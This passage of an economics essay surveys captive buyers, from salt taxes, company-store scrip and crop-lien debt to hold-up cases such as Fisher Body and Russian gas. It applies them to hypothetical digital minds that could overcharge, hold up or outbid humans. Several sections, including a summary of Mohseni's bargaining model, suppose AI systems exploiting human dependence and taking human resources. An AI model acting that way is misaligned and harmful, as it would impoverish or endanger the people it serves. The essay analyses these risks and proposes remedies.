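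Salt tax revolts sometimes won concessions even when the rebels were defeated. In 1548 rebels in southwestern France, where the king had recently extended the gabelle, killed tax collectors, and the uprising spread to Bordeaux. The king's army put it down, but the region won an exemption the following year and later paid a lump sum to secure it. In 1639 an army crushed a salt tax revolt in Normandy, but the area kept its lower rate. Kings had to consider whether the next revolt might be larger, and whether their soldiers, who came from the same population, would keep suppressing revolts.

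A digital seller protected by machines would have less to fear from revolt, but it might still want to avoid the damage. Better surveillance would help it do that without giving up much profit. The French crown could only guess how high a price people would tolerate, whereas a digital seller might be able to estimate the limit for each town and charge slightly less. People would then pay somewhat lower prices, but they would lose the chance that an occasional revolt would end the monopoly altogether. Charging each person a different price could make revolt harder to avoid, because neighbors who compared bills would find the kind of differences that seem to have angered people along the French border.

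Protests like the Salt March depend on embarrassing a government or making a country difficult to run. Gandhi's campaign needed an audience in Britain and elsewhere that cared how the police treated peaceful protesters. It also exploited the colonial government's reliance on Indian staff and taxpayers. If digital minds did all the necessary work, a human strike would do them little harm, and a protest would help only if some of them cared about human welfare or if humans still had enough votes to change the law.

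Historical rulers also needed their subjects alive and working. Giommoni and Loumeau (2022), in *Taxation with a Grain of Salt*, found that the salt tax had lasting effects on local development and that by 1780 places on the high-tax side of the border were less densely populated. Fewer people meant fewer workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A peasant's most valuable asset was usually the ability to work, which the king could not take all at once, so a moderate tax every year brought in more than a ruinous one.

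People who live on savings are in a different position, because a seller can acquire their shares and land and earn the returns itself. If it earns at least as much on those assets as their owners did, it has no financial reason to take them slowly. Once a customer's savings are gone, a seller that doesn't need human labor has no commercial reason to keep that customer alive.

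## Company stores, truck wages and scrip

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, some private employers had a hold over a few hundred families each, similar to the hold salt monopolies had over whole countries, because they paid the wages and also owned the nearest shop. *Truck* is the payment of wages in goods, or in credit at the employer's shop. *Scrip* is private money, usually paper or metal tokens, that workers can spend only at the employer's store. Lawrence Boyd's *The Company Town* describes a *company town* as one where a single firm supplied the goods and services, hired the police and could keep rival shops out.

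According to e-WV, West Virginia's online encyclopedia, almost 80 percent of the state's miners lived in company houses and shopped in company stores in 1922, compared with 10 percent in Illinois. Coal companies built their towns mostly in remote valleys where nobody else had built houses or shops.

### How a store can undo a wage

Suppose an employer pays a miner 100 dollars a month, and the miner spends all of it at a company store whose prices are 20 percent above those elsewhere. An ordinary shop would sell the same goods for 100 / 1.2 = 83.33 dollars, so the employer has in effect cut the wage by a sixth. More generally, if a worker spends a share s of the wage w at the store, and the store charges a markup k over outside prices, the wage is worth

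w(1 − s + s/(1 + k))

A miner who spent only 60 percent of the wage at the store would have a wage worth 90 dollars.

Debt makes this worse. Suppose the miner's family needs goods that would cost 90 dollars a month elsewhere, where it could buy them and save 10 dollars. At the company store the same goods cost 108 dollars, so each month the family falls 8 dollars short and the store adds that amount to the family's debt. At 2 percent interest a month, the family owes about 107 dollars after a year and 912 after five years. By then, interest alone adds 18 dollars a month.

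By then the money wage hardly matters, because the miner works and gets 90 dollars' worth of goods a month from the store whatever the account balance. The employer will probably never collect the debt, but it can use it to stop the miner from leaving if the courts or other employers cooperate.

### Fishback's evidence on coal miners

WVU Libraries' exhibit *Economic Control* blames company stores for inflated prices and for a cycle in which families drew scrip before payday, had nothing left on payday and drew scrip again. Many histories give roughly the same account. Miners used the term "bobtail check" for a pay envelope marked to show that no wages were due.

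In *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?*, the economist Price Fishback (1986) tested this account for the early 1900s. He used the United States Coal Commission's 1922 survey of store prices, reports by the federal Immigration Commission, Senate testimony, and the business records of the Stonega Coke and Coal Company, which employed about 1,400 men in 1915. Boyd reports that the survey found markups much smaller than 20 percent.

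| Comparison in 1922 | Price difference |
|---|---|
| Stores in the New River district, compared with the city of Charleston | 9% higher |
| Stores in the Kanawha district, compared with Charleston | 5% higher |
| Company stores in southern West Virginia, compared with independent stores | 4.2% higher |
| Company stores in Alabama, compared with independent stores | 7% higher |

In other districts, prices were no higher than in the nearest city. In New River, freight charges explained about half of the price gap for flour and 22 percent of the gap for oats. Miners in southern West Virginia spent about 45 percent of their budgets on food, so a 4.2 percent markup on food would have cost a miner about $1.80 out of every $100.

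Miners also received part of their pay in cash. Scrip was an advance that the company deducted from wages on payday. For most miners, the deduction was no more than 60 percent of their pay, and companies seldom carried a debt for longer than two weeks. But miners who sold scrip because they needed cash before payday lost heavily. In West Virginia in 1908, saloons and independent shopkeepers paid 65 to 85 percent of its face value, and most companies banned the practice.

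Net profits at the Stonega stores were 10 to 15 percent of sales between 1910 and 1915 and averaged about 6 percent from 1916 to 1929. The earlier figure is high enough to suggest some market power.

### Wages, rents and prices as a package

Fishback argues that competition for miners limited what stores could charge. Suppose two mines each pay 100 dollars a month, and a family spends 45 dollars of it on food. If one mine raises its food prices by 20 percent, the same food costs 54 dollars, and the mine has to pay 109 dollars to keep the family as well off as before. The owner gains nothing, because the extra 9 dollars the store takes in goes back out in wages.

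Some evidence suggests that miners compared store prices and living conditions as well as wages. In 1916 one mine owner attracted workers by cutting store prices "to the bone." Companies that provided unusually good sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid wages about 3.4 percent lower. At Stonega, between 16 and 37 percent of the men whose travel the company had arranged left without working a day, often for other mines.

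Sources disagree on how often miners quit. A later article by Fishback, quoted in Bet On It's *Unfettered*, puts separations in coal mining in 1921 at about 115 per hundred workers a year, almost the same as in manufacturing. Marketplace's *In a company town, how much power does the company have* (2024) cites a 1923 report in which miners from company towns quit at twice the rate of workers in other industries. Either figure shows that debt did not stop most miners from leaving, but those who kept leaving may have been looking for a decent employer and not finding one.

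The same argument applies to company housing. An independent landlord in an isolated valley could have charged a monopoly rent, and the mine would have had to raise wages to cover it. By owning the houses, the mine could keep both rents and wages down. Marginal Revolution's *In Defense of the Company Town* (2015) adds that a miner who owned a house beside the only mine would have been tied to one employer. Fishback found that company rents were similar to rents elsewhere. But the mines also wanted the power to evict strikers, and leases usually let them do so on five days' notice.

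### Where competition for workers was weak

Workers' ability to leave keeps prices down only if they can reach an employer who offers something better. Boyd built a food price index from the Coal Commission's data and compared whole mining districts. Food was up to 15 percent cheaper where few miners lived in company towns, as in Illinois and Ohio, and real incomes in a district like Illinois were about 70 percent higher. He concludes that miners moved easily within a district but not between districts. If every mine within reach charged high prices, changing mines would not have helped.

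His comparison doesn't isolate the effect of company stores. Illinois miners had a strong union, for example, which probably explains part of their higher income. But comparing company stores with independent stores nearby can understate the effect. An independent shop with only one competitor can also charge high prices, so both may be expensive even if the gap between them is small.

Some companies clearly did use their position. In the 1910 census of mines, many companies reported that they lost money on mining and stayed in business through sales to their workers. A 1913 article by Lawrence Lynch found that companies sold miners black powder, which the miners needed to blast coal, at an average markup of 62 percent. Store prices are also harder than wages for a distant job seeker to learn. Fishback notes that in a downturn a company could therefore raise store prices before it cut wages.

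*Labor Market Institutions in the Gilded Age of American Economic History* gives a broader reason for doubt. When the price of a firm's product rose, its employees earned significantly more than very similar workers elsewhere, which would not happen in a perfectly competitive labor market. Workers went on strike to win a share of these gains, and the government often helped employers break the strikes.

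### Merchant credit in the cotton South

After the Civil War, tenant farmers in the American South depended on country stores as much as miners depended on company stores, although the country stores did not employ them. Ransom and Sutch report in *The trap of debt peonage* that about 80 percent of Black farm operators in the main cotton region were tenants by 1880. Tenants had no money for food, seed or tools until the harvest, and there were few banks to lend them any. Molinari (2002) calculates in *Credit Merchandising in the Postbellum American South* that the cotton states had one bank for every 17,548 people in 1900, compared with one for every 7,337 in the country as a whole. Stores supplied goods on credit and took a legal claim on the growing crop, called a *crop lien*.

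Stores charged one price for cash and a higher one for credit, which let them avoid laws against high interest. A farmer who bought goods at 30 percent above the cash price and paid six months later was paying interest at 60 percent a year, about the average rate that Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated. They argued in *Debt Peonage in the Cotton South After the Civil War* (1972) and in a book five years later that stores used this credit to trap farmers. Stores stood on average 5.5 to 9 miles apart, so each had a "territorial monopoly" over the farmers around it. Merchants would lend only to farmers who grew cotton. That left less land for food crops, so farmers had to buy more food from the store.

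Tenants and farm laborers complained of the same thing in letters to North Carolina's labor bureau in 1887 and 1889, which History Matters reproduces. Several writers report credit prices 50 percent above cash prices, and one puts the true yearly interest rate at 100 to 200 percent. People with grievances were probably more likely to write, so the letters can't show what a typical farmer paid.

Critics questioned both the interest rate and the monopoly. Some thought Ransom and Sutch had overestimated the rate, and others thought it reflected the risk that borrowers could not repay. Claudia Goldin pointed out that the number of stores grew 18.5 percent a year from 1870 to 1875 and 7.8 percent a year from 1880 to 1885, which is surprising if monopolists were keeping competitors out. Brown and Reynolds argued in *Debt Peonage Re-examined* (1973) that if the credit was fairly priced and only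 the provisions were overpriced, new shops would have opened to sell provisions alone, and prices would have fallen.

Ransom and Sutch replied that established merchants had social and political power, that Southerners shunned outsiders, and that landlords could stop tenants from switching stores. In Molinari's alternative explanation, only an established merchant knew which farmers repaid their debts. By charging very high prices, the merchant could signal that local farmers were bad risks and so discourage a rival from opening. In her model, new stores still open where farmers are good risks, so prices can be high even while the number of stores grows.

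Studies differ on how many farmers were trapped by debt. Fishback, in *Debt peonage in postbellum Georgia*, found that debts left over after the harvest were not a major problem there in the 1880s. His other results were consistent with both monopoly and competition. Angelo (1995), in *Wage labour deferred*, argues that most sharecroppers were trapped, but that planters were more responsible than merchants, partly through labor-contract laws. Some of those laws gave debt a force it lacked in the coalfields. Alabama, for instance, presumed that a worker who took an advance and then quit was guilty of fraud, until the Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1911.

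### Pullman

George Pullman's railroad car company built a town for its workers on the edge of Chicago. The company owned all the houses and sold the tenants water and gas. A federal commission later found that rents were 20 to 25 percent higher than for similar housing nearby, leaving aside the town's parks and other attractions. Strikers complained that gas cost $2.25 per thousand cubic feet, three times the price in a neighboring district. But the town was expensive to build and maintain, and the rents earned the company less than 4 percent a year on its investment, short of its 6 percent target.

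After a financial panic in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter and left rents unchanged. Workers could legally live elsewhere, and some did, but many believed the company favored its own tenants when it chose whom to lay off. A local minister reported that one man had two cents left from his pay after rent. Workers could have responded to the pay cut by leaving if labor had been scarce, but in a depression there were few other jobs.

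The workers struck in May 1894. From late June, members of the American Railway Union across much of the country refused to handle trains with Pullman cars. A federal court ordered them to stop, President Grover Cleveland sent troops, and the strike collapsed in July without winning lower rents.

### What the laws forbade

British governments had legislated against truck for centuries, but the main law was the Truck Act of 1831. It required employers in listed trades, including coal, iron and textiles, to pay wages in coin. It also voided any contract that dictated where workers spent their wages, and let workers paid in goods claim their wages in money as well. Employers could still deduct rent and some other items if the worker agreed in writing.

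*Scrip as private money, monetary monopoly, and the rent-seeking state in Britain* argues that the government acted to protect its profit from issuing money as well as to protect workers. In some areas scrip made up 38 percent of all wages.

The Truck Amendment Act of 1887 covered nearly all manual workers except domestic servants. It barred employers from dismissing workers over where they shopped and from charging interest on wage advances. Under the Truck Act of 1896, employers could impose fines, or deductions for damaged goods or materials, only if the terms were written or posted and the amounts were fair.

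American states passed similar laws, though courts blocked some of them at first. In 1886, Pennsylvania's supreme court struck down a ban on store orders, ruling that it interfered with workers' freedom to make contracts. Tennessee passed a law in 1899 requiring employers to redeem scrip in cash, and the United States Supreme Court upheld it in 1901. Even so, scrip was common in remote areas until the middle of the twentieth century, according to ADP's *Coal company scrip paid to miners often left them deep in debt*.

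Unions won some of the same protections by bargaining. Testimony published by Lone Dissent describes a coal contract, due to expire in 1937, under which no miner had to live in a company house or trade at a company store. Cars and highways also weakened company towns, because miners could drive to another shop or live farther from work.

Illinois went further in 1898, when its supreme court ruled that the Pullman company's charter allowed it to make railroad cars but not to own a town, and ordered the company to sell the property it did not need for its business. The company sold most of the houses over the next decade.

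### Customers who live on capital

The main limit on company stores was the employer's need for workers. A mine that charged a family 9 dollars more for food had to pay 9 dollars more in wages or risk losing the miner. A digital mind that sold food but had no use for human workers would not face this limit and could keep the 9 dollars.

Unlike miners, people who live on dividends or interest can move to wherever food and housing are cheapest, and they receive money that any shop will accept. Overcharging them would require control of most of the shops they could reach, or collusion among the owners. However, companies could bring back a form of truck by paying dividends in credit at their own stores. The Truck Acts would not have prevented this, because they protected only wages.

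Credit might be the greater danger to people with property. A mine had little reason to lend a miner more than two weeks' pay, since the miner had nothing to offer except future work. Someone who owns land or shares can borrow much more against them and lose them all. In the cotton South, merchants took over the farms of landowners who could not repay them. If a store's credit prices forced a farmer with $500 worth of land to borrow an extra $50 each year, the debt would equal the value of the land within ten years, even without further interest.

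A North Carolina law protected a family's home from ordinary creditors. It did not protect a home that the owner had mortgaged, so merchants asked for mortgages. One farmer who wrote to the labor bureau called the law "the father of the mortgage system" and wanted it repealed.

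## Hold-up: when a buyer depends on one supplier

Some buyers start with many sellers and end up with one, because they reorganize their lives around the seller they pick. Miners in a remote valley, by contrast, had one store from the day they arrived. *Hold-up* occurs when one partner demands better terms after the other has become dependent in this way. *The holdup game* (2020) credits the economist Victor Goldberg with reviving the term in 1976. Goldberg pointed out that a firm can choose among several suppliers before it builds a plant on a particular site, but that afterward its supplier faces less competition and can "hold up" the firm.

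### Competition before the commitment

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains hold-up with the example of a printing press. An owner installs a press for a publisher, who agrees to pay 5,500 dollars a day. Each day, the owner spends 1,500 dollars running the press and 4,000 paying it off, so he just breaks even. The only other publisher nearby would pay 3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its payment to just over 3,500, and the owner does better to accept than to refuse.

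The owner would then lose nearly 2,000 dollars a day. Without the second publisher, the loss could reach 3,000, because the press would earn only 1,000 a day elsewhere after running costs. Klein and colleagues call the amount at risk an *appropriable quasi-rent*, the part of an asset's earnings that depends on a particular partner.

The press owner could also hold up the publisher. A newspaper loses money every day it fails to appear, so a threat to remove the press can work even if carrying it out would be illegal. Klein and colleagues note that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who could wait, generally did not. People who need food or heat can wait even less than a newspaper publisher can.

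Hold-up doesn't require a monopoly in the usual sense. Any number of firms could have supplied the press, and new ones could enter the business freely, but the buyer came to depend on the one it chose. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change from many bidders to one partner the "fundamental transformation." It creates a *captive buyer*, who has no practical alternative supplier. A regulator who counted the sellers in the market would miss the problem, because the buyer is captive only as a result of its earlier choice.

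### A settlement without farms

Suppose a settlement of 10,000 people grows its own food at a cost of 2,000 dollars per person per year. Ten digital suppliers compete to feed the settlement, and the winner offers a ten-year contract at its own cost, 1,200 dollars per person per year. The settlement accepts, sells its farm machinery and builds houses on its fields. It saves 80 million dollars over the ten years.

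When the contract ends, the supplier asks for a higher price. Rebuilding the farms would take two years and 50 million dollars, and emergency food from far away would cost 10,000 dollars per person per year in the meantime. Over the next ten years, refusing would cost 200 million dollars for emergency food, 50 million for rebuilding and 160 million for eight years of farming. The total is 410 million dollars, or 4,100 dollars per person per year, so the settlement would accept any price below that.

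| What the settlement can fall back on | Highest price it would accept, per person per year |
|---|---|
| Working farms | $2,000 |
| Two years of stored food, then new farms | $2,100 |
| Emergency shipments, then new farms | $4,100 |
| Nothing | everything its people own |

At close to 4,100 dollars, the second contract costs 210 million more than farming would have, well over twice what the first one saved.

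Suppliers who foresaw this would compete for the first contract. The second contract could earn the winner 290 million dollars, so a supplier might offer the first ten years of food free and add a cash bonus. In theory, this would compensate the settlement in advance, but the people who ate the free food might not be the ones who paid later, and they might have spent the bonus. A very cheap first offer can therefore be a sign that the supplier expects its customers to be unable to switch later.

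### Coal contracts and car bodies

Power plants next to a coal mine face a similar risk, and they sign long contracts to limit it. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. Contracts were longer when more of the two sides' investment depended on the relationship, as it did for plants next to a mine and in regions where little coal was sold outside long-term contracts. This is good evidence that firms expect hold-up and try to prevent it, but it doesn't show how often hold-up happens.

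The most famous example of hold-up involves Fisher Body and General Motors (GM), though economists still disagree about whether it happened. In 1919 GM agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 percent, and bought 60 percent of Fisher's shares. The contract protected Fisher, which had to expand its factories for GM, but stopped GM from buying elsewhere. In the original account by Klein and colleagues, demand for closed cars then soared, GM thought Fisher was charging too much, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to GM's. GM bought the rest of the company in 1926.

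Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, replied that "there is no evidence that a holdup occurred." Every body plant Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 stood near a GM plant. The companies had argued about who should pay for the plants, and GM paid for at least one. GM also gave several of the Fisher brothers senior jobs, which would have been odd if they were exploiting the company. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found that the two companies trusted each other before the merger. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, concluded that GM bought Fisher largely because it feared the brothers would leave.

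Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, accepted that the new plants were near GM's but argued that the hold-up took another form. In 1922 Fisher persuaded GM to put up half the capital for the new plants, while the price formula stayed the same. If a plant needed one dollar of capital for every dollar of yearly costs, Fisher's margin gave Fisher a 17.6 percent return on its capital when it supplied all the capital and 35.2 percent when it supplied half. Such a hold-up would have moved money from GM to Fisher without making production less efficient, so the location of the plants can't show whether it happened.

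### Russian gas

Russian gas exports are a closer parallel to food and heat, although politics probably mattered at least as much as money. In 2005 Ukraine paid 50 dollars per thousand cubic meters, far less than Western Europe did. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, demanded 230 dollars and cut off Ukraine's supply on January 1, 2006. Three days later Ukraine agreed to pay 95 dollars for a mixture of Russian and cheaper Central Asian gas. Ukraine had some leverage because about 80 percent of Russia's gas exports to the European Union (EU) crossed Ukraine. During the cut-off, several EU countries lost about a third of their Russian deliveries.

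In January 2009 another dispute over prices and debts stopped all Russian gas from flowing through Ukraine for nearly two weeks. In Bulgaria, which got almost all its gas from Russia by a single route, some factories closed and some homes lost heating. Germany could draw on stored gas and other suppliers. The next year Ukraine obtained a discount of up to 100 dollars per thousand cubic meters by letting Russia keep its naval base in Crimea for another 25 years. A captive buyer may have to give up assets it would not normally sell.

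Both sides then worked to depend less on each other. Russia built pipelines under the Baltic and Black Seas to bypass Ukraine. Ukraine began importing gas from its western neighbors and stopped buying directly from Russia in 2015, though some of the gas it imported was resold Russian gas.

In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 percent of the EU's gas imports. Gazprom met its long-term contracts that year but sold little beyond them and let the storage sites it controlled in Europe run low. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Gazprom demanded payment in rubles and cut off several buyers that refused. By September it had also stopped deliveries through Nord Stream, its main pipeline to Germany. The European wholesale gas price rose from around 20 euros per megawatt-hour in the late 2010s to more than 300 in August 2022.

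Europe replaced most of the gas within about a year. Imports of liquefied natural gas, which arrives by ship, rose by about 60 percent in 2022. Consumption fell by 13 percent, partly because of mild weather. Germany built its first import terminal in less than a year. By 2023 Russia's share of EU gas imports was about 15 percent. But governments had set aside more than 500 billion euros to help with energy bills, and poorer importers such as Pakistan, which could not match European prices, had blackouts.

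The cut-offs also hurt Gazprom, which in 2023 reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years. Gazprom needed its customers' money, and they had time to find other sellers. A digital supplier might not need the money, and customers without food would have weeks rather than months to find another seller.

### Bargaining when refusal means death

The standard theory of how two sides divide a gain comes from the mathematician John Nash. Each side has a *disagreement point*, which is what it gets if talks fail. In Nash's solution, the two sides choose the terms that maximize the product of their gains over their disagreement points. For the settlement without farms, the price p maximizes

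(4,100 − p)(p − 1,200)

which gives 2,650 dollars, halfway between the most the buyer would pay and the supplier's cost. With working farms, the price would be 1,600. A more patient supplier might have more bargaining power and get more than half of the gain. If it got 90 percent, the settlement without farms would pay 3,810 dollars.

When refusal means death, even an equal split can take everything. Suppose a person with 500,000 dollars needs a lifetime supply of food, which costs the seller 60,000, and has no other way to eat. Let D be the value in dollars that this person places on being alive and fed but penniless. The buyer's gain from a deal is D + 500,000 − p and the seller's is p − 60,000. An equal split gives

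p = (D + 560,000) / 2

up to the 500,000 dollars the buyer has. Once D reaches 440,000, the price is the buyer's whole fortune. When American regulators weigh safety rules, they value preventing one death at more than 10 million dollars. The calculation treats every dollar as equally valuable, though. A buyer who cared much more about the last few thousand dollars would probably keep something.

Klein stresses that a hold-up can occur without deception, as long as the contract fails to cover some change in circumstances and the damage to the seller's reputation would be too small to deter the seller.

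### Mohseni's model

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) applies bargaining theory to humanity as a whole. It compares how well off humans were before AI, their *baseline*, with how well off they would be if they and AI stopped cooperating. After such a breakdown, humans could be worse off than the baseline, because AI might take land, energy or materials from them by fighting or outbidding them. Bargaining guarantees humans only as much as they would have after a breakdown, even if that is below the baseline.

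In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans with a share x get a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are when humans use them. Before AI, humans had the whole unit and s was 1, so their baseline payoff is about 0.63. If AI makes resources three times as productive, humans need only a third of them to be as well off as before. In general, they need a share of 1/s.

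Humans have two kinds of leverage. AI may depend on things they supply, such as labor or chips, and they may be able to impose costs on AI if talks fail. Let θ be AI's productivity without human help, as a fraction of its full productivity, and let γ be the cost humans could impose, as a fraction of AI's maximum output. If AI doesn't care about humans, it will leave them above their baseline only if

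1/s < 1 − θ + γ

AI's overall capability does not appear in this condition, but it matters indirectly because Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will need humans less and that any damage humans can do will be smaller relative to AI's output. Competition among AIs for human partners can raise the human share to at most 1 − θ, which falls to zero as AI becomes independent of humans.

Humans can do badly even while AI needs them completely. Suppose s is 3, θ and γ are zero, and humans would lose half their baseline payoff if talks failed. Suppose also that AI must leave humans at least 5 percent of resources to keep their labor and institutions going. If AI has nearly all the bargaining power, humans get about 13 percent of resources in the model, and half the payoff they had before AI. They accept because refusing would be no better. There is no war, and the agreement wastes nothing.

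Mohseni also solved the model for more than 16,000 combinations of parameters. In 62 percent of them, some division would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, even if AI cared nothing for humans. Bargaining produced such a division in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

One objection is that AI might always need people, since new kinds of human work could keep appearing. Mohseni accepts that AI's dependence on people need not end in that case. The model assumes that AI grows more independent and that the harm humans could do declines. Another objection is that AI could leave humans alone. Mohseni agrees that humans would keep their baseline if AI took nothing they have, but replies that AI with open-ended goals would want their resources. Being left alone would be a disaster for people who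 have dismantled their farms, so dependence can lower their disagreement point even if AI wants nothing of theirs.

The model also treats all humans as one party for most of its results. When Mohseni allows several groups to supply the same input, AI can play them off against each other, and each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Only a group that controls something AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, then has leverage, and other people depend on how that group treats them.

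Another objection is that laws could protect humans regardless of their bargaining power. Mohseni agrees that laws could do this if they remained binding, but argues that either another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself would then enforce them. Whether AI would care enough to leave humans a small share is a separate question.

### Remedies

The settlement could have signed a longer contract. American coal buyers signed long contracts for decades, and when coal prices fell in the mid-1980s, mines and power plants mostly kept to them. *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution* reports that the average contract length fell from about 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s. Long contracts can be expensive. American power plants would together have saved an average of 2.9 billion dollars a year by buying all their coal at the current market price, according to a study by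 Jha described in *Research shows risk aversion determines coal contracting behavior of US power plants*.

Courts may also be too slow to help a hungry buyer. Klein and colleagues cite the case of the manufacturer Westinghouse, which canceled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later the courts had not decided the lawsuits, and the customers who settled had accepted much less than the contracts promised. A contract that sets the price for a century could also trap the buyer if circumstances change, much as GM's contract kept it from buying car bodies elsewhere. Mohseni adds that humans should negotiate binding commitments while they still have leverage, because later ones would reflect AI's greater bargaining power.

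Keeping a second supplier limits the damage, as the second publisher did for the press owner. The second supplier must have capacity ready, which means paying for pipelines or warehouses that stand partly idle. It must also be independent of the first, because two copies of one digital mind with a shared goal would offer no protection.

Concern for its reputation restrains a seller more when it has many customers who can still leave. Coase found that GM had good relations for decades with A. O. Smith, a maker of car frames that had a lot of equipment useful only for GM's cars. But suppose the settlement's supplier normally earned 5 percent on yearly sales of 12 million dollars, or 600,000 dollars. A hold-up could bring in up to 29 million a year, so the supplier might have to lose about 48 other customers of the same size before the hold-up left it worse off. Settlements that had already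 dismantled their farms could not leave. Reputation also fails to protect customers near the end of a relationship, and a customer whose savings are nearly gone has little future business to offer.

The remaining remedy is for the buyer to own the asset that produces the supply. In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that no contract can cover every situation, and that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. A settlement that owned its farms and hired digital minds to run them could dismiss a manager who demanded too much. It could instead own only the most specialized equipment. Coase learned in the 1930s that customers sometimes bought such equipment even when it stood in a supplier's factory. However, a manager who no longer controls the farm has less reason to improve it.

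Owning a supplier also doesn't secure the skills needed to run it. Freeland argues that buying Fisher Body created a hold-up problem for GM. According to *The holdup game*, the Fisher brothers threatened in 1934 to leave GM together, which William du Pont described as "almost a hold up." People who owned farms that only one digital mind knew how to run would face the same problem. To avoid it, they would need several unrelated minds that could do the work, or enough people who still knew how to farm.

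## Rising land and energy costs in competitive markets

Food could become unaffordable even if thousands of independent farms competed for every customer, because other bidders could drive up the price of farmland. This doesn't require a powerful seller or a captive buyer, so breaking up large farms or keeping a second supplier would not prevent it.

### Land and the highest bidder

The economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 why some land earns more than other land. Suppose a town needs all the wheat from two fields. The better field yields 5 tonnes a year and the poorer one 3, and each costs 600 dollars a year to farm. Nobody will farm the poorer field unless wheat sells for at least 200 dollars a tonne. At that price the better field brings in 1,000 dollars, which leaves 400 after costs. Farmers compete to use it, so its owner can charge nearly all of that 400 dollars. The 400 dollars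 is *Ricardian rent*, the extra income that land earns because it is better than the worst land in use.

Rent does not affect the price of wheat here. If the owner of the better field charged no rent, wheat would still cost 200 dollars a tonne, because the town would still need the poorer field. Ricardo concluded that high grain prices cause high rents, not the other way around.

His conclusion changes when the land has another use. Suppose a solar power company offers 300 dollars a year for either field. The poorer field will now grow wheat only if its harvest brings in 900 dollars, so the price has to rise by half, to 300 dollars a tonne. If the town still buys all 8 tonnes, it pays 800 dollars more. The owner of the poorer field gets 300 of that and the owner of the better field gets 500. The farmers earn nothing extra, and the town pays the higher price even though the solar company never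 gets a field.

### A hectare of wheat

An average hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes a year, at roughly 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram. At 2,500 kilocalories per person per day, which allows for some waste, a hectare feeds about 13 people. American cropland rents for around 400 dollars per hectare a year, so the land needed to grow one person's wheat rents for about 31 dollars a year.

A solar farm on the same hectare would produce roughly 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. The most its operator can pay for the land is whatever remains after all other costs:

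highest bid = output × (price of electricity − cost of producing it without land)

If electricity sells for 40 dollars per megawatt-hour and costs other than land come to 35, the operator can pay up to 5,000 dollars a year for the hectare, more than twelve times the farm rent. To match that, a farmer would have to sell wheat for about 1,300 dollars a tonne more than today.

| Yearly rent per hectare | Land cost of one person's wheat | Increase over today |
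|---|---|---|
| $400 (farm rent) | $31 | none |
| $5,000 (solar bid) | $385 | $354 |
| $500,000 (solar bid after a hundredfold rise) | $38,500 | $38,400 |

Most people in rich countries could afford an extra 354 dollars a year, about a dollar a day, but many people elsewhere could not. An extra 38,400 dollars a year is 25 times what a healthy diet now costs in a high-income country. Current diets would cost even more, because the world uses about two and a half times as much cropland per person as this wheat diet requires.

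For land bids to rise a hundredfold, the price of electricity would have to rise only about 13-fold, to 535 dollars per megawatt-hour. The operator's other costs would stay at 35 dollars per megawatt-hour, so nearly all of the increase could go to the landowner. People would also pay far more for heating and cooking. Cheaper solar panels alone could not raise bids a hundredfold. Even if everything except land were free, an operator selling at 40 dollars per megawatt-hour could bid no more than 40,000 dollars per hectare.

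Solar companies can already outbid many farmers, but bread is still affordable because the companies want so little land. At 1,000 megawatt-hours per hectare a year, solar farms would need about 30 million hectares, an area equal to 2 percent of the world's cropland, to generate all the electricity the world now uses. High bids raise food prices much only when the bidders want so much land that they would take land farmers need.

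### Humans and machines as users of resources

Economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as tools. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats them alike. Both use up resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labor. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. In his simplest model, total output is

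Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1 − α)

where T is a fixed supply of land and energy, L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m measure how productive each is. In a competitive economy, a share α of output goes to whoever owns the land and energy. Each population grows when its members get more than they need to maintain themselves and shrinks when they get less.

Human and machine labor are interchangeable in this model, so wages are proportional to productivity. Suppose a machine does the work of ten people and costs as much to maintain as one person. If wages are the machines' only income, they will multiply until those wages barely cover maintenance, and a human will then earn a tenth of what a person needs to survive. Machines that also own land can survive on lower wages, which pushes human wages down further.

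People could still live on rent if they owned land. At one extreme in the model, humans own all the land and receive all the rent, while the machines are, in Korinek's words, "emancipated but broke." At the other extreme, machines own the land and produce only for each other, and the economy keeps working without human customers.

In this model, human wages and the human population both fall toward zero as machines become more productive, unless machines have no property rights, have no use for the resources needed to produce human goods, or need something that only human labor can make. This result presumably depends on people eventually losing or selling their land, since they could otherwise live on the rent. In a price squeeze, digital minds do have property rights, and if they could do every job, they would not need human labor. Human survival in the model would then depend on whether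 digital minds wanted the same land and energy as humans.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe a possible course in two stages. At first, machines mostly compete for things people hardly use directly, such as silicon, and humanity as a whole gains from trading with them. Later, there are so many machines that they bid up the prices of land and energy beyond what ordinary people can pay. This is a version of Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that population tends to grow until there is barely enough food to go around. People might not starve, but Korinek and Stiglitz think the human population could shrink as more and more people decide they can't afford the space and education they want for their children.

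### Returns to scale

Matthew Barnett reaches a similar conclusion about wages in his essay for Epoch AI. If someone could duplicate every worker, machine and piece of land on Earth, total output would double and wages would stay the same. But nobody can duplicate land. In his model, output is

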